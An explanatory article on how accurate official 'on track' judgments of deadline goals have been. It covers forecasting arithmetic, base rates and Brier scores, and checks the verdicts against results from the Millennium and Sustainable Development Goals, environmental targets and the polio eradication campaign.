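# How reliable are official judgments that safety goals will be met in time?

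## What does it mean to say a goal is on track, and how can the claim be checked?

Governments, international organisations and companies often set deadlines for safety goals. The United Nations aimed to cut the death rate of children under five by two-thirds between 1990 and 2015, and the European Union has many environmental targets for 2030. An on-track verdict is an official statement, made before the deadline, on whether a goal will be met in time. If the answer is no, it is also called an off-track verdict. The verdict usually comes from an interim assessment, a formal review of progress partway to the deadline.

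A minister may move money away from a goal reported to be on track, or find more for one reported to be off track. AI companies and governments now make similar statements about whether safety research will be ready before more capable AI systems arrive. In older fields such as child health and pollution control, many deadlines passed long ago, so we can check whether such statements were right.

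### How assessors reach a verdict

The simplest way to judge whether a goal is on track is to extend the past trend. The UN does this for its Sustainable Development Goals, which have 169 targets, most of them due in 2030. The UN Statistics Division's *Technical Note for Progress Assessment* (2026) describes the method. Statisticians take an indicator's average yearly growth since 2015, project it to 2030, and calculate how much of the distance from the starting value to the target the world would have covered by then. A target counts as on track if the result is 95% or more. Results between 50% and 95% are labelled "moderate progress, but acceleration needed", and lower results are labelled marginal progress, stagnation or regression. Thirty of the 169 targets have too little data to assess.

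Anyone can repeat this calculation, but its weakness is that the result depends on which past years are used to project the trend. The World Bank pointed out in 2013 that child deaths fell by 1.2% a year between 1990 and 1995 but by 3.9% a year between 2005 and 2012. Over 25 years, the first rate would reduce deaths by about 26% and the second by about 63%, close to the UN's target of two-thirds.

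A second method is to model the expected effects of policies. In its 2025 report on 28 EU targets for 2030, the European Environment Agency gives official projections precedence over other evidence if they reflect current policy and match the indicator in scope and dates. It notes that past trends reflect only the past context. Someone must choose which policies to include in the model. The agency usually counts only those that the EU has adopted and for which there is evidence of a result by 2030. A ministry that also counted its announced plans would get a more favourable projection from the same model.

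Some on-track claims are expert ratings, often in traffic-light colours. The Office for Environmental Protection, the watchdog that monitors the government's environmental promises in England, rates each promise green (largely on track), amber (partially on track) or red (largely off track). According to its *Methodological Statement*, it bases the rating largely on expert judgement, with trends and projections as evidence. NISTA (2026), the British authority that oversees major government projects, uses the same colours to rate how likely a project is to deliver on time and on budget. Many of its ratings come from the official in charge of the project. NISTA substitutes its own rating only where it has supported or independently reviewed the project in the past six months.

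Experts can catch problems that a formula misses. The UN's calculation rated the target for preserving the genetic diversity of crops and livestock as on track. Experts at the responsible agency objected that the world was still far from maintaining the diversity of farmed animals, and the UN Statistics Division lowered the rating by one step. However, an outsider cannot reproduce an expert judgement the way they can recalculate a growth rate.

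### The required rate

Whatever the method, one number is worth working out separately. The required rate is the yearly pace of change needed from now on to reach the goal by its date. For something that ought to fall, such as a death rate, it is

required rate = 1 − (target level ÷ current level)^(1 ÷ years left)

The UN goal on child deaths was to cut the death rate by two-thirds in 25 years. One-third to the power of 1/25 is 0.957, so the rate had to fall by about 4.3% a year. (UN documents give 4.4% because they compound continuously instead of once a year.) If a country's rate falls by only 2% a year for the first 15 years, a bit under half the required pace, it is still at 74% of its starting level. To reach 33% in the remaining ten years, it must then fall by about 7.65% a year, almost four times as fast as before.

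The world missed its target for reducing child mortality, and the annual fall needed to meet it rose as the deadline approached. UNICEF's *Progress for Children* (2004) started from 93 deaths per 1,000 births in 1990 and a target of 31, and found that the rate had to fall by 7.5% a year from 2002 on. UNICEF's *Levels and trends in child mortality* (2013) put the required fall at 15.6% a year for the last three years, compared with the 3.9% that countries had recently achieved. A later UN estimate, reproduced by the mapping project Worldmapper, put it at 20.8% a year for the last two.

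The 2013 figures show how people can honestly disagree about what "on track" means. On the day they came out, the World Bank described the recent rate of 3.9% as close to the average needed to be on track. It was close to the 4.4% the world had needed from 1990 onwards, but far below the required rate, which had risen to 15.6% by then. Official methods also differ in which required rate they use. The FAO, the UN's food and agriculture agency, compares growth since the starting year with the growth required from that same year. Where a target has a number, the European Environment Agency can compare the past ten years with the pace required for the years that remain. In the invented example above, the FAO's method would compare 2% with 4.3%, and the European Environment Agency's would compare 2% with 7.65%. Both show a shortfall, but only the second shows how much faster progress would have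 to be from here.

Labels can hide the required rate of progress. Under the UN's 2026 rule, a steady fall of 2% a year would cover 59% of the distance to a two-thirds cut and earn the label "moderate progress, but acceleration needed", though the acceleration needed is nearly fourfold. For targets with no number attached, the rule counts any improvement of 2% a year or more as on track, so the same 2% fall could earn either label depending on whether the target was numerical. UNICEF's "on target" band in 2004 was also generous, since it included countries where deaths were falling by as little as 1.3% a year if they were within five points of target. UNICEF counted 90 countries as likely to reach the goal, but listed 37 that had kept up a fall of 4.4% a year or more.

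### Scoring verdicts against results

Once the deadline has passed, a verdict counts as correct if the assessor called the goal on track and it was met on time, or called it off track and it wasn't. The two possible errors are false reassurance, when a goal called on track is missed, and a false alarm, when a goal called off track is met.

If governments meet 30 of 100 goals, a fairly good assessor might have called 80% of the 30 successes on track, but only 40% of the 70 failures.

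| | Goal met | Goal missed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-track verdict | 24 | 28 (false reassurance) | 52 |
| Off-track verdict | 6 (false alarm) | 42 | 48 |
| Total | 30 | 70 | 100 |

An "on track" verdict from this assessor is right in 24 cases out of 52, or 46%, and an "off track" verdict is right in 42 out of 48, or 88%. The 80% is the share of successful goals that had been judged on track, not the chance that a goal judged on track will succeed.

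Most of the gap comes from the base rate, the share of comparable goals that governments meet on time, which is 30% here. If governments met 60 of the 100 goals and the assessor were as good as before at telling which ones would be met, an on-track verdict would be right 75% of the time. If they met only 10, it would be right 18% of the time. Readers therefore need some idea of how often similar goals are met to judge how far to trust a verdict.

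The base rate also explains why the percentage of correct verdicts is a poor score. The assessor in the table is right 66 times out of 100, but a cynic who called every goal off track would be right 70 times. Meteorologists met this problem in the 1880s. The National Weather Service's *The Start of Tornado Forecasts* reports that Lieutenant John Finley of the US Army issued 2,803 forecasts, 100 of them for tornadoes, and claimed an accuracy of at least 95.6%. He would have scored 98.2% by forecasting "no tornado" every time. *The Finley Affair* (Murphy, 1996) recounts that criticism began within six months. The assessor's verdicts are still more useful than the cynic's because they distinguish between goals. Goals called on track have a 46% chance of success, compared with about 12% for those called off track.

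An off-track verdict is easy to get right when a goal is far out of reach. The World Bank's *How should countries set realistic and ambitious development targets?* argues that the UN deliberately set some of its 2030 targets as aspirations, and that at a normal pace of development many countries are more than a century away from ending poverty or giving everyone clean water. To set more realistic targets, the paper proposes looking up how long other countries typically took to make the same progress. Those times also give a rough base rate for goals whose deadlines are still ahead.

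A yes-or-no verdict doesn't record how confident the assessor is. If assessors attach probabilities to their verdicts, we can check their calibration, meaning whether the things they call 80% likely happen about 80% of the time. *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950) includes such a check on 85 rain forecasts. Rain fell on only about half of the occasions when the forecaster had put its chance at 80% or more.

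Glenn Brier, a statistician at the US Weather Bureau, also proposed what is now called the Brier score. It is the average, over all forecasts, of the squared difference between the stated probability and the result (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). Zero is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. (Brier's original version counted the error on "rain" and on "no rain" separately, so it ran from 0 to 2.) Because the differences are squared, forecasters get their best expected score by stating the probability they actually believe. A forecaster who believes the chance is 70% can expect a score of 0.21 by saying 70%, and 0.30 by saying 100%.

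In the invented case, suppose the assessor uses "on track" to mean an 80% chance that the goal will be met and "off track" to mean a 20% chance. The Brier score is then 0.244. Giving every goal the base rate of 30% would score better, at 0.21. The assessor does well enough at separating goals that will be met from those that won't, but is far too confident in the "on track" verdicts. Keeping every verdict but changing the probabilities to 46% and 12.5% would improve the score to 0.182.

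Statisticians can split the score to show this. *How to measure metacognition*, a paper on how well people judge their own accuracy, gives the standard formula. The score equals the variance of the outcomes plus the calibration error minus the resolution, which measures how well the verdicts tell cases apart. Here that is 0.21 + 0.062 − 0.028 = 0.244. The calibration error is the part an outside reader can correct, given a record of how earlier verdicts turned out.

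Few official bodies publish probabilities. The European Environment Agency comes closer than most, with four verdicts that distinguish high from low confidence. But a "high degree of confidence" could mean 80% or 99%, and if the goal fails, a 99% forecast gets a much worse Brier score than an 80% forecast.

### Why the record is hard to score

The table simplifies real goals, and some verdicts change the outcomes they predict. In January 2026, *Actions now will determine whether key 2030 environmental targets are met* (Office for Environmental Protection, 2026) reported that the government was off track. The Office, which is the watchdog for England, was plainly hoping to be proved wrong. If ministers respond and the targets are met, the table will record a false alarm even though the warning served its purpose. NISTA's system includes such a response, since a red rating brings in extra experts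 to rescue the project.

A scorer can at best treat such a warning as conditional. NISTA defines its rating as the likelihood of success if current risks and issues stay as they are, so the scorer has to check whether they changed, for example because new money, a new law or new managers arrived after the warning. An institution can explain a false alarm by saying that the warning prompted action that prevented the failure. It can rarely explain false reassurance in the same way, because it would have to argue that the good news made people reduce their efforts. False reassurances are therefore clearer evidence of how far to trust an assessor.

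Goals can also change. English law required surface waters to reach good chemical status by 2021, but the Office for Environmental Protection now lists the date as 2063. The goal was missed under the first deadline and can't be judged under the second for decades. Setting it aside as "not yet due" would leave a failure out of the score, so the fair rule is to use the deadline that stood when the assessor gave the verdict. The same rule applies to re-baselining, in which managers replace a project's schedule and budget with new ones. Grading rules change too. An indicator with no numerical target that improved at 1.5% a year fell in the middle of three grades in the UN Statistics Division's *Progress Chart Technical Note* (2023) and falls in the second-best of five under the 2026 rules.

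Data often arrive late and are then revised. For the ecological health of rivers and lakes, the English watchdog's report on the year to March 2025 had to rely on trend data that ended in 2019. The starting point for the child mortality goal was 93 deaths per 1,000 in UNICEF's 2004 report, 90 in the 2013 estimates and 91 in the World Bank's *In 2015, the global child mortality rate is less than half its* (2015), so the target level also shifted slightly.

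Vague wording is a bigger problem. The watchdog could not assess a target to bring 40% of England's farmed soil into "sustainable management" by 2028, because there was no agreed definition of the term. It called 16 of the 43 English targets and commitments it looked at "partially on track", according to the British Safety Council's *Government is off track to meet its legally binding commitments*, and 109 of NISTA's 189 projects were rated amber. It is hard to see what result would prove either label wrong. A red rating is not much easier to test. It means that successful delivery "appears to be unachievable", according to BCIS's *Most major infrastructure and construction projects require intervention to stay on track*, yet NISTA says that it does not mean a project will fail. If the scorer leaves out the middle category, assessors can improve their accuracy scores by putting every difficult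 case there.

Fukuda-Parr and Greenstein (2010) argue in *How Should MDG Implementation Be Measured* that the UN's goals for 2015 were political commitments, not planning targets, and so should be judged by whether progress sped up after governments made them, not by whether they were on track. The two tests can give different results. Access to safe water was on track, but only a third of countries had improved faster than before. Checking whether progress sped up is a good way to judge whether a goal did any good, but someone deciding whether to rely on a promise for a certain date needs to know whether it is on track.

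Finally, the answer depends on which cases are counted. Over the year to March 2026, 42 projects left NISTA's portfolio: 26 reported that they had delivered their objectives, seven closed early, eight no longer met the criteria for inclusion and one was replaced by another project. The success rate is 79% if only the deliveries and early closures are counted, and 62% if all 42 projects are. Neither figure shows how many projects met their original dates.

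The timing of a count can also skew it. *Principal investigators over-optimistically forecast scientific and operational outcomes for clinical trials* checked whether the trials that had already reported differed from the rest, since a trial in trouble may report late. A goal can be met years before its deadline but cannot officially fail until the deadline passes, so an early count of dated goals will include too many successes. Anyone who picks cases after the results are in can also find enough famous failures or triumphs to support either view of official judgement. The safeguard is to fix the list of goals and the rules for counting them before looking up any results.

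## Did interim reports on the UN's development goals predict the results?

In September 2000, 147 presidents, prime ministers and monarchs met at the United Nations and adopted the Millennium Declaration. It led to the Millennium Development Goals, a set of eight goals with eighteen targets, most of them due in 2015 and measured from 1990. Over the following years, UN agencies, the World Bank and academic groups regularly published judgments on whether the world, regions and single countries were on track. We now know, at least roughly, how the goals turned out.

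### Verdicts for the world as a whole

The UN and the World Bank both reviewed progress in 2009, six years before the deadline. Fukuda-Parr and Greenstein recorded the reviews' conclusions on poverty, water and child deaths. The conclusions on maternal deaths come from a 2012 review by Countdown to 2015, a group of institutions that tracked the 75 countries where nearly all maternal and child deaths occur. Medical Xpress (2012) reported its findings.

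| Target, 1990 to 2015 | Interim verdict | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Halve the share of people in extreme poverty | "In reach" (2009) | Met, with a fall of perhaps two-thirds |
| Halve the share of people without safe water | On track (2009) | Met in 2010 |
| Cut the death rate of children under five by two-thirds | "Insufficient" progress (2009) | Missed, with a fall of 53% |
| Cut the maternal death rate by three-quarters | Nine of 75 countries on track (2012) | Missed, with a fall of about half |

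The child mortality result is the World Bank's figure. The maternal mortality result comes from *Findings from the Field* (2015), in which PHCPI, a partnership that works on primary health care, summarizes Countdown's final report.

All four verdicts correctly indicated whether the target would be met, but the results were not hard to predict. Nineteen of the 25 years had passed by 2009, and none of the four targets was narrowly met or missed. The indicator for water was also lenient. The target was for safe drinking water, but the UN counted everyone who used an "improved" source, such as a piped supply or a protected well, whether or not anyone had tested the water.

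Forecasts could be right about whether a target would be met but far off about the amount of change. In 2007 Christopher Murray and colleagues predicted in *The Lancet* that child mortality would fall by 27% between 1990 and 2015, according to the University of Washington's *International child mortality goals fall short* (2007). They were right that the world would miss its target, but child mortality fell about twice as much as they predicted. The average decline was 3% a year, compared with about 1.3% in their forecast.

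### Ratings of single countries

Assessors were less accurate about individual countries, and many of their errors were false alarms, in which a country not judged on track went on to meet the goal. In 2010 *Sub-Saharan Africa's Mothers, Newborns, and Children* listed six countries in the region as on track to meet the child mortality goal: Botswana, Cape Verde, Eritrea, Malawi, Mauritius and the Seychelles. A World Bank (2015) press release named ten low-income African countries that had met it. Eritrea and Malawi were on the 2010 list, but Ethiopia, Liberia, Madagascar, Mozambique, Niger, Rwanda, Tanzania and Uganda were not.

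Only Eritrea and Malawi were both rated on track in 2010 and listed among the ten low-income countries that succeeded, so assessors did not foresee the other eight successes. The other four countries rated on track were too rich to be on the low-income list, so the comparison can't show whether their ratings were falsely reassuring.

A 2011 analysis in *The Lancet* also predicted too few successes. It forecast that 31 of 137 developing countries would meet the child mortality goal, 13 the maternal goal and nine both, according to the University of Aberdeen's *New progress report on Millennium Development Goals on child and maternal mortality*. The World Bank's final count for the child mortality goal was 46 low- and middle-income countries. The difference of 15 countries is large for a forecast made four years ahead, though the two counts rest on different estimates.

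One reason is that progress sped up. According to the World Bank, child mortality in sub-Saharan Africa fell about two and a half times as fast between 2000 and 2015 as it had in the 1990s. Anyone who averaged progress since 1990 was combining the slower 1990s with the faster years that followed.

Assessors were also working with old data. Countdown's 2008 report rated Ghana as making "no progress". It put child mortality at 115 deaths per 1,000 births in 2007, barely down from 120 in 1990. On those figures, the rate would have to fall by 12% a year to reach the goal. *Achieving MDG 4 in Sub-Saharan Africa* contrasts this rating with two surveys from 2007 and 2008 and tries to explain why Ghana's child deaths had been falling faster. Ghana was one of 26 countries rated as making no progress. According to *Countdown to 2015 for Maternal, Newborn, and Child Survival*, only 16 of the 68 countries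 that Countdown assessed that year were rated as on track.

Some regional judgments may have been too optimistic. Around 2008 the UN judged five of ten developing regions to be on track to meet the child mortality goal, including North Africa and the former Soviet republics in Europe, according to *Child Health and Mortality*. In the World Bank's final results, two regions, the Middle East and North Africa and Europe and Central Asia, fell slightly short. The World Bank's regions are larger, though, so North Africa alone may have met the goal.

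### The forecasts of 2004

In 2003, UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan called the goals ambitious but "technically feasible". The economists Clemens, Kenny and Moss (2004) replied in *The Trouble with the MDGs*, eleven years before the deadline, that most developing countries would miss most of the goals, however much aid they received.

They based this on how fast countries had changed in the past. For child mortality, they imagined that the UN had set the same goal in 1975, with a deadline of 2000. Of the 109 countries with data, 33 would have met it, and only one of those, Indonesia, had started with an income below $1,600 a head. Maternal deaths had to fall by 5.39% a year to meet the goal. In the 1990s, they had fallen by 2.1% a year in the median country and 1.15% in the median poor country.

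Schooling changed even more slowly. A typical country with half its children in primary school took about 36 years to reach 80% and 58 years to reach 90%. None of the 90 countries examined had ever moved fast enough to go from 80% to 95% in fifteen years.

In *Eleven Years Later, Were We Right About the Trouble with the MDGs?* (Center for Global Development, 2015), Charles Kenny, one of the three, judged that their predictions had been "pretty strong" on development trends. The world had halved poverty, as predicted. Far fewer than half of the countries with data were on track to meet the goals for hunger, primary schooling, child deaths or maternal deaths. Sub-Saharan Africa had missed the goals for poverty, nutrition, health, education, water and sanitation.

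Kenny was assessing predictions he had helped make, and some of his assessments are generous. In 2004 he and his two co-authors called it "almost certain" that most developing countries would miss their national poverty targets. By 2015, 49% had met them and the World Bank expected another 8% to do so by the end of the year, which would make a majority. The three had also expected a "substantial majority" of countries to reach equal schooling for girls and boys, but only 53% did. On water and sanitation, they said only that progress "could" be fast enough, which no result could contradict.

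Still, their method did well compared with the official ratings. The goal they imagined for 1975 gives a base rate of 30%, and about a third of low- and middle-income countries met the real one. The two groups of countries differ, so some of that match may be luck. They had warned that history "can be a fickle guide to the future", and by relying on it they misjudged which countries would succeed. They saw no recent precedent for widespread success in poor countries, yet twelve low-income countries cut child mortality by two-thirds.

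Their political forecast was wrong. They feared that unreachable targets would make well-run countries look like failures and lead donors to give up. Kenny found that most countries missed most targets but the goals still had a reputation as a huge success, so the UN suffered little in 2015 for having promised too much in 2000.

### How much of the 2015 result was measured?

For many countries, the 2015 results that this section has so far treated as facts were partly forecasts. *Monitoring country progress and achievements by making global predictions* (Boerma, Victora and Abouzahr, 2018) looked at the data behind the final judgments on child and maternal deaths in 81 countries, which account for about 90% of the world's child deaths and 95% of its maternal deaths.

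Most of these countries do not register every death. Their figures come mainly from household surveys, in which interviewers ask women about the children they have had and about sisters who have died. The answers cover the years before the survey, usually five for child deaths and seven for maternal deaths. The agencies then need time to process the results, and a statistical model extends the trend to the target year.

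Boerma and colleagues found that the median country's latest data point was for 2010 for child mortality and 2008 for maternal mortality. Only 38% of the countries had child mortality data for 2012 or later, and only 7% had maternal mortality data that recent. Seven countries had collected nothing new since 2000, and five had no usable data at all. If a country's progress had sped up in the last five years before the deadline, the final assessment would usually not have shown it. Boerma and colleagues compare the assessment to awarding school qualifications based on predictions made when the pupils started school.

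They also checked the predictions against ten countries' surveys from 2015 and 2016, published after the final verdicts. For child mortality, the median gap between prediction and survey was 15% for the UN and 19% for the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME), Murray's group in Seattle. For maternal mortality, in the eight countries with new data, the gaps were 35% for the UN and 55% for IHME.

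Some of that gap would appear even if the predictions were perfect, because a survey's five-year average is centred about two and a half years before the interviews. Where child mortality is falling by 4% a year, the average will be about 10% higher than the current rate. Boerma and colleagues do not assume the surveys are correct either. They want agencies to label predictions as predictions and to publish figures for years closer to the latest data.

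This uncertainty matters more to a claim of success when the result was close to the target. Suppose a country started at 120 deaths per 1,000 births, so that its target was 40, and the model's estimate for 2015 was 37. If the true rate was 15% higher, it was about 43 and the country missed its target. The official list of successful countries is therefore uncertain for those close to their targets. It is much more certain that the world as a whole missed the target for child deaths. The estimated global death rate fell by 53%, to 47% of its original level, and the target was 33%, so the true rate would have to be almost 30% below the estimate for the world to have met it.

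Old data also make interim assessments look more accurate than they were. If the last survey was in 2010, a 2012 judgment that a goal was on track and the "result" for 2015 both extend the trend up to that survey, so they will tend to agree whatever happened after 2010.

### Is faster progress the better test?

Jan Vandemoortele, who co-chaired the UN group that drew up the goals in 2001, thought it was a mistake to rate countries as on or off track. He argued that the group had based the targets on global trends and had never meant each country to meet them. In his view, the targets were meant to encourage countries to make faster progress. Fukuda-Parr and Greenstein tested whether progress had accelerated and found that it had not in most countries and on most indicators.

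The choice of test matters a lot for some countries. In Burkina Faso, primary school enrolment had risen faster than in the typical country since 1960, and faster than in today's rich countries in the nineteenth century. Clemens and colleagues still expected the country to miss the education goal, and asked whether people should question the country's success or the target. The title of Byass's *A Successful Failure* refers to South Africa, where child mortality was already fairly low in 1990, before the worst of the HIV epidemic. The country later made large reductions, but the rate changed little over the whole period.

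As the deadline approached, Sumpter, a mathematician at Uppsala University, and two colleagues made a similar case. They used data up to 2000 to model what could reasonably have been expected of each country by 2015. They concluded that the problem was the UN's expectations rather than the countries' progress. Liberia and Tanzania were among their examples of countries that had missed the goal but done better than the model predicted. In September 2015, however, the World Bank listed both as having met the goal, so it was still unclear in the final year which countries had missed it.

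Hamid Tabatabai of the International Programme on the Elimination of Child Labour objected that the UN kept contradicting Vandemoortele in its own documents. Tabatabai agreed that the goals were presumably meant to speed up progress. But the UN called them "time-bound" in its reports and regularly said which regions were on track, and Annan had called them feasible. Those claims about a date can be false whatever the goals were for. If Vandemoortele was right about the purpose, the agencies should not have published those ratings.

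Acceleration is also hard to measure, because a country where 97% of people already have clean water cannot speed up much. For the UN's later goals, *Appendix for "How is the World Doing on the SDGs?"* (Kharas, McArthur and Onyechi, 2024) therefore leaves out countries that were already within five percentage points of a 0% or 100% target. It then tests whether each remaining country's trend changed significantly in 2015.

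Even a clear change in trend does not show that the goals caused it. In *More Money or More Development*, Kenny and Sumner (2011) found some faster-than-expected progress after 2000 but thought it was hard to attribute to the goals. Kenny found in 2015 that child mortality had fallen notably faster than before, but he saw little sign of a change in trend for the other health and education targets.

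### The goals for 2030

In 2015 the UN replaced the Millennium goals with the 17 Sustainable Development Goals. The UN's *Progress towards the Sustainable Development Goals* (2026) rates 15% of the 139 targets with enough data as on track and 21% as making moderate progress. Another 32% show marginal progress, 17% show none, and 15% are further from being met than in 2015. Of all 169 targets, including the 30 without enough data, about one in eight is rated on track.

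The share has barely changed in recent years. It was 17% in 2024, according to The Express Tribune (2024), which differs from the current share by about three targets. The broader share that includes moderate progress was 35% in 2025, according to VOV World's *Five years to go, UN sounds alarm on SDG progress* (2025), and is 36% now. Comparing shares back to 2015 would mean little, because the UN had data for only about half of its indicators in 2016 and has since changed its grading rules.

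News reports can overstate the share of targets on track. News On AIR's *Only 36% of global SDG targets on track, says UN report* (2026) more than doubled the share by including targets with moderate progress, which may be heading for only half the required improvement.

A trend can quickly stop being a useful guide, as happened with extreme poverty. The share of people in extreme poverty fell from nearly 14% in 2015 to roughly 11% in 2019. In early 2020, extending that trend would have given a projection of about 3% by 2030. Then the pandemic pushed poverty up. The UN now estimates 10% for 2026 and expects about 9% in 2030.

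Child mortality has fallen by only 13% since 2015, or about 1.5% a year, to 37.4 deaths per 1,000 births. To reach 25 by 2030, it would need to fall by about 6.5% a year from 2024. The UN estimates that maternal deaths would need to fall by 14.8% a year to meet their target, far faster than any past decline. Yet the world is on track for 90% of births to have a skilled attendant by 2030, so meeting a target for a service doesn't guarantee the result the service is meant to produce.

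The child mortality target has already been met by 134 countries, and the UN expects six more to meet it by 2030. This is largely because the target is a fixed level, which rich countries had reached long before 2015. The Millennium goal instead required each country to cut its own rate by two-thirds, which was hard on countries like South Africa that started with fairly low rates.

Other organisations publish their own ratings. In *The SDG Index and Dashboards*, Fuller, Iablonovski and colleagues (2026) rate 16.5% of targets as on track and expect the world to achieve none of the 17 goals. They work for the Sustainable Development Solutions Network, which brings together universities and research centres. Their figure is close to the UN's 15%, but the network and the UN differ on what is on track. The network includes indicators from outside the UN system, such as the Press Freedom Index,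 and it counts new HIV infections among the five measures most on track, while the UN says progress on HIV has stalled.

Ratings of the same country can differ even more, depending on whether the assessor looks at improvement or at the distance left. Since 2015 Ethiopia has gained more points on the network's headline index than any other large country, but it still ranks 141st out of 169 on the full index. Assessors may also disagree on the underlying numbers. The UN and IHME publish separate estimates of child mortality, and Alkema and You (2012), in *Child Mortality Estimation*, traced the differences to each group's data and modelling methods. In Boerma and colleagues' ten-country check, the new survey's estimate fell outside the UN's uncertainty range in two countries and IHME's in four.

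## What does the record of disease campaigns show?

Eradicating a disease means ending its spread everywhere and permanently. Most of the Millennium targets were for cuts of a half or two-thirds, and a country that fell slightly short still had most of the benefit, but a campaign that falls slightly short of eradication has to continue because the disease can spread again from wherever it survives. The polio campaign has missed one deadline after another since 2000, so it provides many official statements to check.

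Poliovirus spreads mainly through faeces. Most people who catch it have no symptoms, but about one infection in 200 causes permanent paralysis, usually in a young child. In 1988, when polio was paralysing an estimated 350,000 people a year, the governing assembly of the World Health Organization (WHO) resolved to eradicate it by 2000. WHO, UNICEF, Rotary International and the US Centers for Disease Control (CDC) founded the campaign, now called the Global Polio Eradication Initiative (GPEI). The Gates Foundation and the vaccine alliance Gavi joined later.

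### The polio deadlines

GPEI's plans usually set a target date for stopping the spread of the virus and a later one for an independent commission to certify that it is gone. The commission can do this only after a set period in which nobody has detected the virus.

| Deadline | What officials said beforehand | Wild polio cases |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 | Eradication by 2000 | 719 in 2000 |
| 2005 | Spread to stop by the end of 2004, certification in 2005 | 1,255 in 2004, 1,979 in 2005 |
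| 2012 | Spread to stop by the end of 2012 | 223 in 2012 |
| 2018 | Spread to stop by the end of 2014, certification by 2018 | 359 in 2014, 33 in 2018 |
| 2023 | Spread to stop by the end of 2023, certification by 2026 | 12 in 2023 |
| 2024 | Stopping the spread is "achievable in 2024" | 99 in 2024 |
| 2026 | Spread to stop in 2026 | 48 by 24 October |

The counts from 2018 to 2024 come from WHO's *Polio Global update* (2026), and the latest one from The Sentinel's *World Polio Day 2026* (2026).

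The people who set a target date in a plan may privately expect to miss it, but leaders also made pledges and forecasts. In January 2004 the health ministers of the six countries where polio had never stopped spreading promised to end it that year. They could see the main threat to their promise when they signed it, because Kano, a state in northern Nigeria, had already suspended vaccination over rumours that the vaccine made girls infertile. The suspension lasted until the summer, and the virus spread from Nigeria to about 20 countries that had been free of it.

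In 2012 the number of wild polio cases fell to 223, about a third of the previous year's total, and the next plan from the Global Polio Eradication Initiative (GPEI) set a goal of stopping the virus by the end of 2014. Outbreaks in Syria and the Horn of Africa then pushed the 2013 count up to 416. Bill and Melinda Gates, whose foundation is one of the campaign's largest donors, wrote in early 2017 that the world would see its last case that year if conflict areas stayed stable. There were 22 cases in 2017, the fewest in any year until then, and 176 in 2019.

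Officials were repeatedly wrong about when the last case of polio would occur, but the campaign has still prevented an enormous amount of paralysis. Two of the three types of wild poliovirus are extinct, and even the 1,979 cases in 2005 were more than 99% below the 1988 estimate.

### The Independent Monitoring Board

In 2010, two decades into the programme, the Global Polio Eradication Initiative (GPEI) got an outside assessor, the Independent Monitoring Board, which has since published 24 reports. The Board is chaired by Liam Donaldson, a former chief medical officer of England, and has three other members. At a yearly meeting, they question people who run the programme and officials from the affected countries. In 2025 they heard from almost 100 people over more than 30 hours, according to the Board's *The Glass Mountain* (2025). The Board takes much of its data from GPEI but does its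 own analysis, and it does not show the programme drafts of its reports.

Two of the Board's four members have held senior posts in organisations that founded GPEI. Tom Frieden ran the CDC, and Ala Alwan was a WHO regional director. GPEI also asks the Board for particular pieces of work, such as a mid-term review in 2023.

The Board made its most impressive judgment in October 2011, when it concluded, fourteen months before the end-2012 deadline, that the programme was not on track. Cases were falling fast, from 1,352 in 2010 to 650 in 2011, so anyone judging by the trend would have been more hopeful.

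The 2023 review covered two goals, both due by the end of that year. GPEI had promised to stop wild polio and to stop the spread of type 2 vaccine-derived poliovirus. Vaccine-derived virus comes from the oral vaccine, which contains live, weakened virus. Where too few children are vaccinated, the weakened virus can pass from child to child for long enough to regain its ability to paralyse.

The Board found the programme "off track" on wild polio, with a very high probability of missing the goal. It called the vaccine-derived virus "not under control" and expected the programme to miss its goal for that virus too. Both predictions were correct. WHO counted 12 cases of wild polio and 396 of type 2 vaccine-derived polio for 2023.

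In a reply published at the end of the year, GPEI said it could stop wild polio in 2024, if it kept up intense efforts and managed future risks, and vaccine-derived polio in 2025 (summarised in the Independent Monitoring Board's *The Long Goodbye*, 2024). WHO has since counted 99 wild cases in 2024 and 228 cases of type 2 vaccine-derived polio in 2025.

| Verdict | Who gave it | Did the spread stop in time? |
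|---|---|---|
| Off track to stop wild polio by the end of 2012 | Board, 2011 | No |
| Off track to stop wild polio by the end of 2023 | Board, 2023 | No |
| Will miss the goal for vaccine-derived polio in 2023 | Board, 2023 | No |
| Stopping wild polio is achievable in 2024 | GPEI, 2023 | No |
| Stopping vaccine-derived polio is achievable in 2025 | GPEI, 2023 | No |

Both statements look like false reassurance, though the case would be clearer if GPEI had given a probability. GPEI could answer that "achievable" is weaker than "on track" and that its conditions were not met, and the wording allows that defence. But the programme was largely responsible for managing the risks itself, and a health minister planning for 2025 would have taken the reply as good news.

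The Board's perfect record is limited evidence of skill, because the programme has missed every deadline so far and anyone who always said "off track" would have been right just as often. The 2023 judgment was also easier to make because it came only about twelve weeks before the deadline, when children were still catching the virus.

The Board's list of 20 risks is better evidence of skill, because identifying specific risks takes more than general pessimism. The Board named southern Khyber Pakhtunkhwa, a province in north-west Pakistan, as probably the greatest risk. It also worried about the Pakistani city of Quetta, which had not yet had to contain a return of the virus, and about Kandahar in southern Afghanistan. In June 2024 Quetta had its first paralytic case in four years. By the end of that year the virus was spreading again in Kandahar too.

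Even so, the Board was too hopeful in 2023. It urged the programme to achieve both goals by the end of 2024, and it later described its 2023 report as expressing "cautious optimism" that the programme was nearing success. It had some grounds for optimism. The number of genetic clusters, or families, of wild poliovirus in the two remaining countries had dropped from twelve to two, and one of those two disappeared in November 2023. The virus had also returned to Karachi and other parts of Pakistan where it had long persisted, but it had not become established there again.

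Within months those strongholds were infected again. The Independent Monitoring Board partly blamed Pakistan's caretaker government, which took office before the February 2024 election and tried to change how the programme was managed and funded. The Board had listed the election as a risk but underestimated its effect.

The Independent Monitoring Board was more pessimistic in its 2025 report. Polio cases in Pakistan and Afghanistan were 13% lower than at the same point in 2024, but the Board saw no evidence of "transformative change". Although Afghanistan had reported only two cases that year, the Board warned of an explosive outbreak in Kandahar, where the authorities did not allow house-to-house vaccination.

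### The count in late 2026

The Afghan figure did not stay low. By the last week of December 2025, WHO (2025) had confirmed nine cases there and 30 in Pakistan. As late results came in, the Afghan count for 2025 rose to 21 and the two countries' total rose from 39 to 52, so the December count had missed a quarter of the cases now known. Border closures had left a backlog of untested samples from October onwards, according to WHO's *Statement of the forty fourth meeting of the Polio IHR Emergency Committee* (2026).

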